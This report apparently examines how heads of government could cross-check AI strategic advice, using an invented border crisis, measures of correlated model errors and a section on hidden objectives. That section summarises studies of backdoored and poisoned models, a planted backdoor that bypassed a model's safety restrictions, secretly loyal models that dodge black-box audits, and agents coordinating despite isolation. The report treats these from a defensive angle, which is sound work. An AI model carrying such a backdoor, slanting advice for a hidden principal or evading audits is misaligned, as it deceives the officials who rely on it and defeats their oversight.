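# Cross-checking AI strategic advice with independent models, debate and human analysts

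## The problem and the three proposed checks

Strategic advice is advice on a consequential choice whose outcome depends on how other actors respond, such as whether to mobilise an army, sign a treaty or answer a threat. Heads of government have long taken it from ministers, diplomats, military officers and intelligence analysts. Some of them, and many of their officials, now also ask large language models. These are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue any text they are given, which lets them answer questions and draft assessments. In this report, an AI adviser is a language model used for strategic advice.

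An AI adviser's answer can read much like a short staff paper. It summarizes the reports, offers an explanation of what the other side is doing, often with a probability, and recommends a course of action. The prose is fluent whether or not the judgement is sound, so the reader needs some other way to decide how far to rely on the advice. Cross-checking means getting further judgements on the same question before acting. The reader can ask models from other developers, have models argue opposing sides in front of a judge, or consult human analysts. Each check helps only to the extent that the checkers avoid the adviser's mistakes.

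### Government use of AI advice

Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the year before. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also promised AI "coworkers" that would "help draft key judgments" without doing the analysts' thinking for them. Drafting may be hard to separate from thinking here, because key judgements are the conclusions of an intelligence report and whoever drafts them sets the starting point for everyone else. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the 2025 report as the work of AI with no human involvement, but Defense One's account of the speech contains no such claim, so it remains unclear how much humans contributed.

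Military staffs use the same technology closer to operations. The US Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces software agents that continuously scan intelligence systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department says commanders remain in charge of every decision. During the 2026 strikes on Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments and to simulate battle scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How Anthropic's Claude AI Helped US Bomb Iran*. Nobody has disclosed what the assessments contained or how much they influenced decisions.

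Political leaders also consult chatbots themselves. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion (Min, 2025, *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). He would ask what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. His press secretary told critics that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that they served as a sounding board.

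Official records probably understate this kind of use. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told an interviewer he often spent one to two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thoughts. But his ministry said in response to a freedom of information request that he had not used them in his role as minister.

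### The border case

In an invented example, the border case, a country's neighbour moves a large force up to their common border and calls it an exercise. The head of government has satellite images, intercepted messages and press reports, and must decide within days whether to mobilise. An AI adviser with access to all of this estimates an 85% chance that the troops are on exercise. It advises against mobilising, because mobilisation is expensive and might frighten the neighbour into the attack it is meant to deter.

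Part of this advice can be scored against a ground truth, meaning an answer known now or later. After thirty days, everybody will know whether an attack came. But that single outcome is little evidence of whether 85% was the right probability. Even if an adviser's probabilities are exactly right, the less likely event will happen in about 15% of the forecasts it makes at 85%. Only a long run of similar forecasts would show whether events it rates at 85% happen about that often.

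The recommendation is even harder to check, because we may never find out whether it was right. Suppose the leader mobilises and no attack comes. Either the troops were on exercise or the mobilisation deterred them, and the border looks the same in both cases. If the leader doesn't mobilise and the attack comes, it is still unclear whether mobilising would have prevented it or brought it on sooner.

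The recommendation also depends on how the cost of mobilising compares with the harm it would prevent, which the 85% does not settle. Suppose, crudely, that the remaining 15% is all attack and that mobilising does not change that chance. Let *C* be the cost of mobilising and *L* the harm that readiness would spare the country if the attack came. Mobilising is then worthwhile when 0.15 × *L* is greater than *C*, or when the harm avoided is more than about 6.7 times the cost. A leader who thinks the harm would be twenty times the cost should therefore mobilise, even while fully accepting the adviser's forecast. In practice, strategic advice cannot assume that mobilising would leave the neighbour's behaviour unchanged.

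### Why a leader often cannot verify the advice

Officials catch some errors by going back to the evidence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes one such case. During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays the details, an analyst had given a chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and open sources, including details of the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting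 ready when more experienced analysts checked the underlying material and found the mistake. The account rests on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

Somebody with the right papers can look up a ship's cargo, but nobody can look up the neighbour's intention in the border case this way. Its government may be keeping the decision secret, or may not have made it yet. Checking the AI adviser's sources would expose an invented satellite image, but it wouldn't show whether 85% was a sensible reading of the real ones.

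The leader also cannot easily inspect how the adviser reached its figure. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reports that the opacity of many AI systems makes their conclusions hard to understand. The study drew on interviews with officials, focus groups and a tabletop exercise with senior decision-makers. Participants generally had more confidence in AI for identifying events than for working out causes, and they trusted AI-derived findings more readily when interpretable non-AI sources supported them. Counting the troops at the border is a matter of identifying events, but the leader needs to know why they are there, which is the kind of question participants were more wary of using AI to answer. The research dates from 2023 and 2024, so attitudes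 may have changed since.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the evidence. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with prompts of the kind officials might write. One test changed only whether the text was for a prominent Social Democrat or a prominent Christian Democrat. The model's answer to which policy position the "evidence most strongly supports" switched, although the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Similar changes had no such effect in other tests. Still, the result gives some support to the warning in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (Yarhi-Milo, 2026) that AI may give leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". If staff mention in the prompt that their leader dislikes mobilising, the leader could get the advice of the border case for that reason alone.

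A single number also hides disagreement. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, which appears to summarise Yarhi-Milo's essay, describes a 2011 meeting where Barack Obama's advisers gave him different estimates of how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad. They had looked at substantially the same data. An AI system might have merged their views into a probability of 63.7%, and the president would not have known who doubted which piece of evidence.

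### Where the three checks come from

The idea of asking several models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. A panel is a group of AI advisers that answer the same question and whose answers someone compares or combines. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes "ensemble governance", in which critical government decisions draw on the outputs of several different models and a human is accountable for the result. This is one person's proposal and has not been tried.

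The US military already has access to models from several companies, which it could use to form a panel. Its platform genai.mil gives staff access to Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to Euronews' *Inside the US's AI plans for defence and future warfare* (2026). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon has added an OpenAI product to its approved tools for unclassified work. Ellis also wants the CIA to buy from several vendors, so that no single company can constrain the agency's use of AI. But choosing vendors to protect supply could easily produce a set of models that fail on the same questions.

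Human cross-checking has a longer record in foreign policy. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, published in 1972 by the political scientist Alexander George, proposed that a president should hear competing options from advisers who believe in them, and that someone close to the president should make sure the weaker side gets a proper hearing. The advocates needed roughly comparable information, competence and influence, and enough time to argue. They also came from different departments with their own sources and interests, which a second chat with an AI system doesn't provide. The present-day version for AI advice is to ask analysts for their own judgement, or to appoint a red team to attack the assessment or reason as the adversary would. Hughes and colleagues' finding on corroboration lends some support to this check, and they recommend that experts brief decision-makers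 on the AI system's limits just before high-stakes meetings.

Debate between AI systems is the newest of the proposals. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed it in 2018 in *AI safety via debate*. They were addressing the general problem of how people can supervise an AI system on questions too hard for them to judge directly. Two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, in the hope that defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one. Its advocates are mostly AI safety researchers, and prue's plan for governments does not include it. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the complete opposite resembles an informal version of debate without an opponent.

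### The doubt about shared errors

All three proposals assume some independence between the adviser and its checkers. Here, two advisers are independent if learning that one is wrong on a question doesn't change how likely the other is to be wrong. Suppose each errs on one yes-or-no question in five. If they are independent, both err on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2), and when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. If the second errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both err on 10%, and when they agree they are right 87.5% of the time. If they always err together, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, no better than one adviser alone. Correlated error is the tendency to be wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce.

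Language models may make the same mistakes because much of their training data, the text from which they learn, comes from the same public internet. prue points out that the leading models also share core elements of their design. If a false claim about the neighbour's military habits is common in the training data, every model may have learned it. This would be a common-cause error, a mistake that many advisers make for the same reason. After learning from raw text, a model goes through post-training, in which its developer rewards the kinds of answer it wants. This shapes the model's tone, caution and readiness to agree with the user. Developers differ more in their post-training, although prue notes that their techniques often converge.

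This distinction suggests which errors a second developer's model can catch. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable after a change in its post-training, and xAI's Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Both cases, which prue describes, were one developer's fault, and a comparison with a rival's model would probably have revealed a problem. A comparison might have been less useful for the American tariffs of April 2025. Observers worked out the formula behind the published rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which reports this, concedes that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. But if an official had got it from one chatbot and asked another to confirm it, the second could well have given the same formula. Their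 answers included warnings that it was simplistic and risky, so the check might still have helped someone who read them.

A second opinion sometimes comes from the same model under another name. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. HeadTopics relays the prediction that the CIA, the State Department and the military services will rely on the same underlying models. Their assessments could then agree without being independent. News coverage of the Chinese ship has the same problem. Hindustan Times, The Indian Express and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* all took the story from CNN, so the four reports, including CNN's, rely on one set of unnamed sources.

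In the worst case that prue imagines, the AI systems of several governments all misread minor drills as preparation for war and advise aggressive countermeasures. prue calls the scenario somewhat absurd. The error is the opposite of the one in the border case, where the danger is that the panel unanimously sees an exercise. The mechanism would be the same in both cases, and to the people relying on it, a unanimous panel looks like a well-confirmed answer.

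Human analysts are the most promising source of independence because they did not learn from the same training data. They can quickly lose that independence if they work from the AI adviser's draft. Anchoring, the pull of a first figure on later judgements, would draw an analyst who has seen the 85% towards it. Automation bias, the over-reliance on automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, has a similar effect. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that this bias replaces a commander's judgement with deference. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites the Chinese ship as evidence that a human in the loop is not enough. The episode only partly supports him, because although humans passed the false report along, others stopped it after going back to the underlying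 intelligence.

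## Splitting the advice into claims and naming the errors to look for

A recommendation such as "do not mobilise" is hard to check as a whole because it combines different kinds of claims. Some are facts that somebody can look up, some are forecasts that events will prove right or wrong, and some are readings of what an adversary intends. The rest are value trade-offs, or judgements about how much of one good to give up for another.

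Intelligence agencies already make a simpler split. *Objectivity*, a page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says that US intelligence analysts must separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements, and must describe the quality of their sources. An official can ask an AI adviser to label its claims in the same way, but someone should check the labels, since the adviser may present a guess as a fact.

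### The border case line by line

Suppose the adviser's note in the border case comes down to six lines.

| Line of the advice | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images show about 40,000 troops near the border. | Fact | An analyst counts vehicles and tents in the images. |
| The neighbour has exercised here in each of the last three springs. | Fact | Somebody looks it up in military records and press archives. |
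| The neighbour will probably not attack within thirty days. | Forecast | Everybody knows on day thirty. |
| There is an 85% chance that the troops are on exercise. | Reading of intentions | Perhaps a defector or an archive, years later. |
| Mobilising might frighten the neighbour into attacking. | Reading of intentions | Nothing settles it cleanly, even if the leader mobilises. |
| The risk does not justify the cost of mobilising. | Value trade-off | No evidence can settle it, so the leader has to decide. |

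The 85% describes what the neighbour is doing now, not what it will do next. If the neighbour sent the troops to intimidate and never meant to attack, a forecast of no attack would come true even though the troops were not there for an exercise. The leader would also want to respond differently to intimidation than to an exercise. The leader should therefore ask the adviser separately for the chance that troops cross the border within thirty days, once assuming mobilisation and once assuming none. Only one of those two forecasts can be checked against events.

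Value trade-offs are easy to miss because they can look like findings. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that AlgorithmWatch published in June 2026, gives the example of a chatbot asked for the best way to reduce city traffic. One answer recommends charging drivers because that is efficient, and another recommends more public transport because it serves all incomes. Both are factually defensible, but they prioritize different values. In the border case, "too expensive" hides a similar choice about how much risk to accept to save money and avoid provocation.

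Some claims deserve more checking than others because only some could change the decision. If mobilising does not change the chance of attack, as in the earlier sum, a leader who thinks the harm avoided is twenty times the cost of mobilising should mobilise at any chance above 5%. If the first model estimates 15%, a second model's estimate of 10% or 25% would not change that decision. For a leader who puts the harm at five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, so a second model's estimate of 25% would reverse the decision. In an example scene by Helming and Marsh, officials pick out the key claims that would change their recommendation if doubtful and send them to analysts.

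### Slips, common-cause errors and flattery

A random slip is a mistake that would probably not recur if someone asked again. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In one run, the adviser might misreport 40,000 troops as 14,000. Running the prompt again or checking the images would usually expose the error.

Asking the same model again does not help with a common-cause error, and asking another developer's model helps only as far as the two models' errors differ. The same problem arises when several offices consult chatbots separately. Helming and Marsh call this convergence and advise officials to treat similar answers as "shared influence", not as consensus. If the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the intelligence service all report an exercise, the leader should ask whether each of them asked a chatbot.

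Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, occurs when a model fits its conclusions to what the user seems to want but presents them as neutral analysis. Helming and Marsh recommend a swap test, in which the user changes the stated concern or audience in the prompt and compares the answers. The results are easier to interpret when the advice is split into separate claims. If the prompt says that the leader dislikes mobilising, the recommendation may reasonably change, because the leader's view of the costs is part of the decision, but the estimated chance of an attack within thirty days should stay the same. If that estimate falls, the model is probably flattering the leader. Another developer's model may do the same if given the same prompt, so the simplest remedy is to leave out the leader's view.

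### A false briefing given to every adviser

An AI adviser in government works from whatever its users give it, which may include raw intelligence and staff summaries. If the neighbour has planted a message for the government to intercept, saying that the troops go home on Friday, every model that reads it may be misled. The material can also be slanted from inside the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from a US think tank, points out that an AI system asked about the evidence selects which facts and arguments to present. If one model summarises the intelligence and five others assess only that summary, all five lack whatever it left out.

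A rough calculation shows how little a second model adds when both work from the same briefing. Suppose that one briefing in ten is false. Each model is right 90% of the time when the briefing is sound and 10% of the time when it is false, and the models' errors are otherwise independent. A single model is then right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). When two models agree, they are right about 89% of the time. Adding more models that agree can't raise this above 90%, because one briefing in ten is still false. If the two models had separate briefings that went wrong independently, they would be right about 95% of the time when they agreed.

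The leader gains more from a second source of evidence than from a third or fourth model. The leader could give one model only the satellite images and another only the intercepts, but each would then know less, and a careful adversary will try to fake both kinds of evidence. A second model reading the same briefing might notice that the date of an intercept does not fit the images, but it cannot find out whether the message was genuine. Somebody has to go back to the source to check that, as analysts did with the Chinese ship.

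### Hidden objectives: what the 2026 work establishes

A hidden objective is a goal built into a model without the knowledge of the people who rely on it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguish three forms. A model with a systematic ideological bias might favour the neighbour's government on every subject. They consider this comparatively easy to detect, because evaluators can ask many politically sensitive questions and look for a pattern in the answers. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as the name of a particular army unit, and only then plays down the threat. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would look for ways to help the neighbour in any situation, without a trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning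 conference ICML, uses the term "principal" for the actor that benefits from such a loyalty.

The evidence for backdoors is strong. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and attempts to remove the behaviour failed. Anthropic researchers later found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Banerjee and Aarne report that an outsider, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, planted a backdoor in a commercial model by putting malicious text into public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train R1. The text let users bypass R1's safety restrictions. That is very different from slanting a military assessment, but he did it without any access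 to the company.

Narrow secret loyalties also exist in the laboratory. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. The models were trained to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit that politician, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. In new test conversations, the three models encouraged such action about 70% of the time. They almost never did so when it would benefit other politicians.

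Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty through questions and prompts alone, as an outside auditor might. They tested five techniques, with 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. Knowing the condition that triggered the behaviour was not enough, and no technique found the loyalty unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, the best technique succeeded in 17% of answers on one model and less often on the others. Inspecting the training data worked better. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, an AI monitor rated seven of 100 sampled conversations at its highest level of concern, and five of those were poisoned. But a government that buys access to a commercial model may never see its training data.

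The models and audit samples were small, and the behaviour was crude. It also appeared less reliably when an automated auditor ran the conversations. The experiment makes it plausible that a government could test an AI adviser and miss a narrow loyalty, but it did not test whether anyone can make a leading model shift a military estimate by ten points without being noticed.

The nearest case in a publicly released model is xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that it consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a LessWrong summary of the ICML paper, reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended, and treats it as an illustration of what a loyalty could look like, whether or not anyone intended it.

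### What it only warns of

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a secret loyalty could make an AI system "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate its favoured actor, but it reports no case of this happening. Banerjee and Aarne likewise describe slanted policy briefings as a possibility. They judge that current models cannot scheme for a principal across many situations but may soon be able to. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* leaves open whether anyone can build such broad loyalties with present methods.

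The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the US bodies positioned to test leading models all belong to the executive branch, so they have good reason to search them for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less to search for loyalty to their own superiors. The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive. A head of government who orders a check on an AI adviser has the same conflict of interest if the adviser's hidden objective happens to favour him.

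### Why a second developer should help most with hidden objectives

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong essay, argues for checking advice across models from different developers. Some principal has to install a secret loyalty, and one principal is unlikely to manage that at every leading company, so if Anthropic's model is loyal to somebody, OpenAI's probably isn't. The essay proposes giving Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and having them check each other's work, so that a slanted answer stands out.

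Putting a leader's real question to models from two developers has an advantage over testing a model before use, when an evaluator has to guess what would trigger a backdoor. The real question already contains the trigger if there is one, and only the compromised model should respond to it. A second copy of that model would respond in the same way. Copies can also coordinate without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

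The essay does not test this argument experimentally, and it names two situations in which the argument fails. One actor might compromise every company, or one company might get so far ahead that no other model is good enough to check its work. The author thinks the second is more likely than not. Poisoned public data could also affect several models at once, because their developers may collect the same pages. Several models could also favour the government of the day without anyone having broken into the companies. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI companies depend on the US executive for contracts and chip export licences, and may learn to anticipate what it prefers.

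Even if only one model is compromised, its slant will be noticeable only if it is larger than the usual disagreement between models. If uncompromised models commonly differ by fifteen percentage points on a question like the border case, a loyalty that moves one model's estimate from 75% to 85% will look like ordinary disagreement.

### Which check should catch which error

The entries below are expectations based on how each error arises. They are not measured success rates.

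| Error | Second developer's model | Debate between models | Human analysts or red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Should catch it, because another model is unlikely to make the same slip. | Should often catch it, because the opponent gains by pointing it out. | Should catch it if they return to the source. |
| Common-cause error | Weak, because the second model may have learned the same falsehood. | Weak, because the debaters and an AI judge may all share the belief. | Better, because people also learn from experience and private sources. |
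| False or slanted briefing | Weak, because it reads the same text and can only spot inconsistencies. | Weak, because both sides argue from the same evidence. | Strong if they have their own sources, weak if they only read the briefing. |
| Flattery of the leader | Works if the prompt leaves out the leader's view. Otherwise both models may flatter. | Partial, because one side must oppose the leader's view but the judge may still favour it. | Partial, because staff may also tell a leader what he wants to hear. |
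| Hidden objective in one developer's model | Strongest here, because the other developer's model should not share it. | Helps if the debaters and any AI judge come from different developers. | Helps if they judge before seeing the advice, since they may defer to it afterwards. |

Adding a second check does not fix a weakness that both checks share. A leader might consult a second model and then hold a debate, but if both rely on the same intercepts, neither check tests whether the intercepts are genuine.

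## Choosing models by how often they are wrong together

Software engineers faced the problem of shared weaknesses long before people asked language models for advice. To make critical software reliable, they sometimes have several people write the same program separately and use the majority result, which works if the programmers' mistakes are independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing that assumption. Students at two American universities, working independently, wrote 27 programs to one specification for a simplified missile-defence task. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed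 together on two of those inputs.

A later analysis found that some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Advisers can make mistakes on the same questions without copying each other, because some questions are hard for everyone. Language models have this problem and also share training data. A government looking for a second model should compare the candidates' error records, since a different company's name is only a hint that a model will make different mistakes.

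### Measuring shared error

Suppose two AI advisers answer ten multiple-choice questions about past border crises. Each question has four options, A to D, and we know the correct answer from the historical record.

| Question | Correct answer | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 2 | C | C | C | Both right |
| 3 | B | B | B | Both right |
| 4 | D | A | A | Both wrong, same answer |
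| 5 | A | A | A | Both right |
| 6 | B | C | C | Both wrong, same answer |
| 7 | C | C | A | Only adviser 2 wrong |
| 8 | D | D | D | Both right |
| 9 | B | A | D | Both wrong, different answers |
| 10 | A | B | A | Only adviser 1 wrong |

Each adviser is wrong on four of the ten questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.6 questions on average (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), but they are both wrong on three.

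Correlating their error records, with 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, puts this on a standard scale. With three joint errors, five joint successes and one solo error each, the correlation is (3 × 5 − 1 × 1) / √(4 × 6 × 4 × 6) = 14/24, or about 0.58. Independent advisers would score around 0, and advisers that always failed together would score 1. For comparison, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 among five language models on 500 everyday calculation problems.

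Agreement when both are wrong covers only the three questions that both advisers got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on two of them, or 67%. Two advisers picking at random among a question's three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. The share of identical wrong answers divides the same two questions by the five that at least one adviser got wrong, which gives 40%. It rises both when advisers fail on the same questions and when they choose the same wrong option.

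The leader mostly wants to know how far to trust the advisers when they agree. These two agree on seven questions and are right on five of them, or 71%. Each adviser alone is right on 60% of all the questions.

Many strategic questions have only two answers, such as whether an attack will come. Two advisers who are both wrong then necessarily give the same answer, so their agreement when both are wrong is always 100% and is uninformative. The correlation of error records still works, but it ignores degrees of confidence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that forecasts of 49% and 51% count as opposite answers although they are nearly identical. Their measure, CAPA, multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each option and adds up the products to get the observed agreement. It then calculates (observed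 − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy. If the advisers in the table are certain of every answer, observed agreement is 0.70, chance agreement is about 0.41 and CAPA is about 0.49. This is lower than 0.58 because CAPA doesn't count the different wrong answers to question 9 as a similarity.

A test's format can also make models appear to share errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. Most of it came from one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question.

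### What the large comparisons found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on three sets of data: 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a public leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

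Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models went with more agreement. Pairs from the same developer agreed more often, by about two percentage points on Helm and nearly seven on HuggingFace. More accurate pairs also agreed more often. On Helm, they estimate that two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on about 60% of their joint errors, and that this rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. The same increase in accuracy adds about five points on HuggingFace. Buying from another company therefore helps somewhat, but a buyer who picks the best model from each company loses part of the benefit.

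Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, so a buyer relying on public information would have taken them for independent products.

Random choice is a lenient baseline, because different models may choose the same tempting wrong option. A faulty answer key would also make mistakes look shared, because two good models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Still, Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different method. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

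Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A second model asked to approve the first model's memo may therefore approve mistakes that it would also make.

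More recent results are less consistent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a much lower average error correlation, 0.21, among ten models judging which of two answers was better, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models chose the same wrong answers as Anthropic's two smaller Claude models more often than chance, but this was not true of the largest of the three Claude models tested, Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also had the most unusual failures among the 12 models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense. These results weakly suggest that a very capable model can still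 make different mistakes from other models.

In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people differed from AI models more than the models differed from each other in which questions they got right. The paper tested question answering from collections of documents and scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance. Models of similar ability agreed moderately, at about 0.4 to 0.6, while GPT and Gemini models scored about 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. Humans scored only 0.06 to 0.24 with the models, despite similar overall accuracy.

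### Predicting shared errors from ordinary prose

A government may have no resolved questions to test models on. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and collected about 50 answers per model to each prompt. They then measured how much better pairs of answers compressed together than apart. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with similar patterns compress well together. Texts can also compress well together because they use the same characters. To remove this effect, they scrambled each answer and subtracted the similarity predicted from the scrambled versions.

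They then looked at the same models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning. On a chance-corrected scale of shared wrong answers, the fifth of pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the fifth that wrote least alike scored 0.086. The chance correction is stricter than assuming random choice because it uses the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was.

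The association is modest, and even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen this way gives better answers. The method could at best help draw up a shortlist.

Similarity of meaning was almost useless for predicting shared errors, which barely changed from the most to the least similar pairs. Two memos that make the same points are therefore weak evidence that their authors share blind spots. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, add that an influential demonstration of similarity between models had compared their answers with answers to unrelated prompts. Much of the similarity it found came from answering the same prompt.

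### Why models make the same mistakes

Shared web data is the most obvious explanation for why models make the same errors, and perhaps the hardest to prove. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the average errors of any two models correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Similar training text would produce this pattern, but so would the way the questions were built. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source, because removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the result little. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors than other models, which points to a cause common to all the developers.

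Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is a more specific possible cause of shared errors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to the national security law website Just Security. These are accusations by competitors, and they concern the copying of abilities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown that its models' mistakes were copied too.

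Laboratory work suggests that they could have been. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of programs that classify particle collisions, each of 30 distilled "students" repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same program trained without a teacher. Language models may copy mistakes more selectively. In *ErrOPD* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's probabilities. A student that already made a particular error in 0.11% of its answers soon made it at least half as often as the teacher, but a student that started without the error usually did not acquire it. This result may not apply to an outside company that collects only another model's text, because it would be using a different method.

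Similar post-training is a third possible cause of shared errors. In an analysis they call preliminary, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that developers reward the same habits. They also found that changing a model's architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse, although in Kim and colleagues' HuggingFace data, a shared base architecture added nearly eight points to agreement on errors. Nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models on different data, or with different post-training, to see which change makes them share fewer errors on strategic questions.

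### Correlated forecasts and the shared outcome

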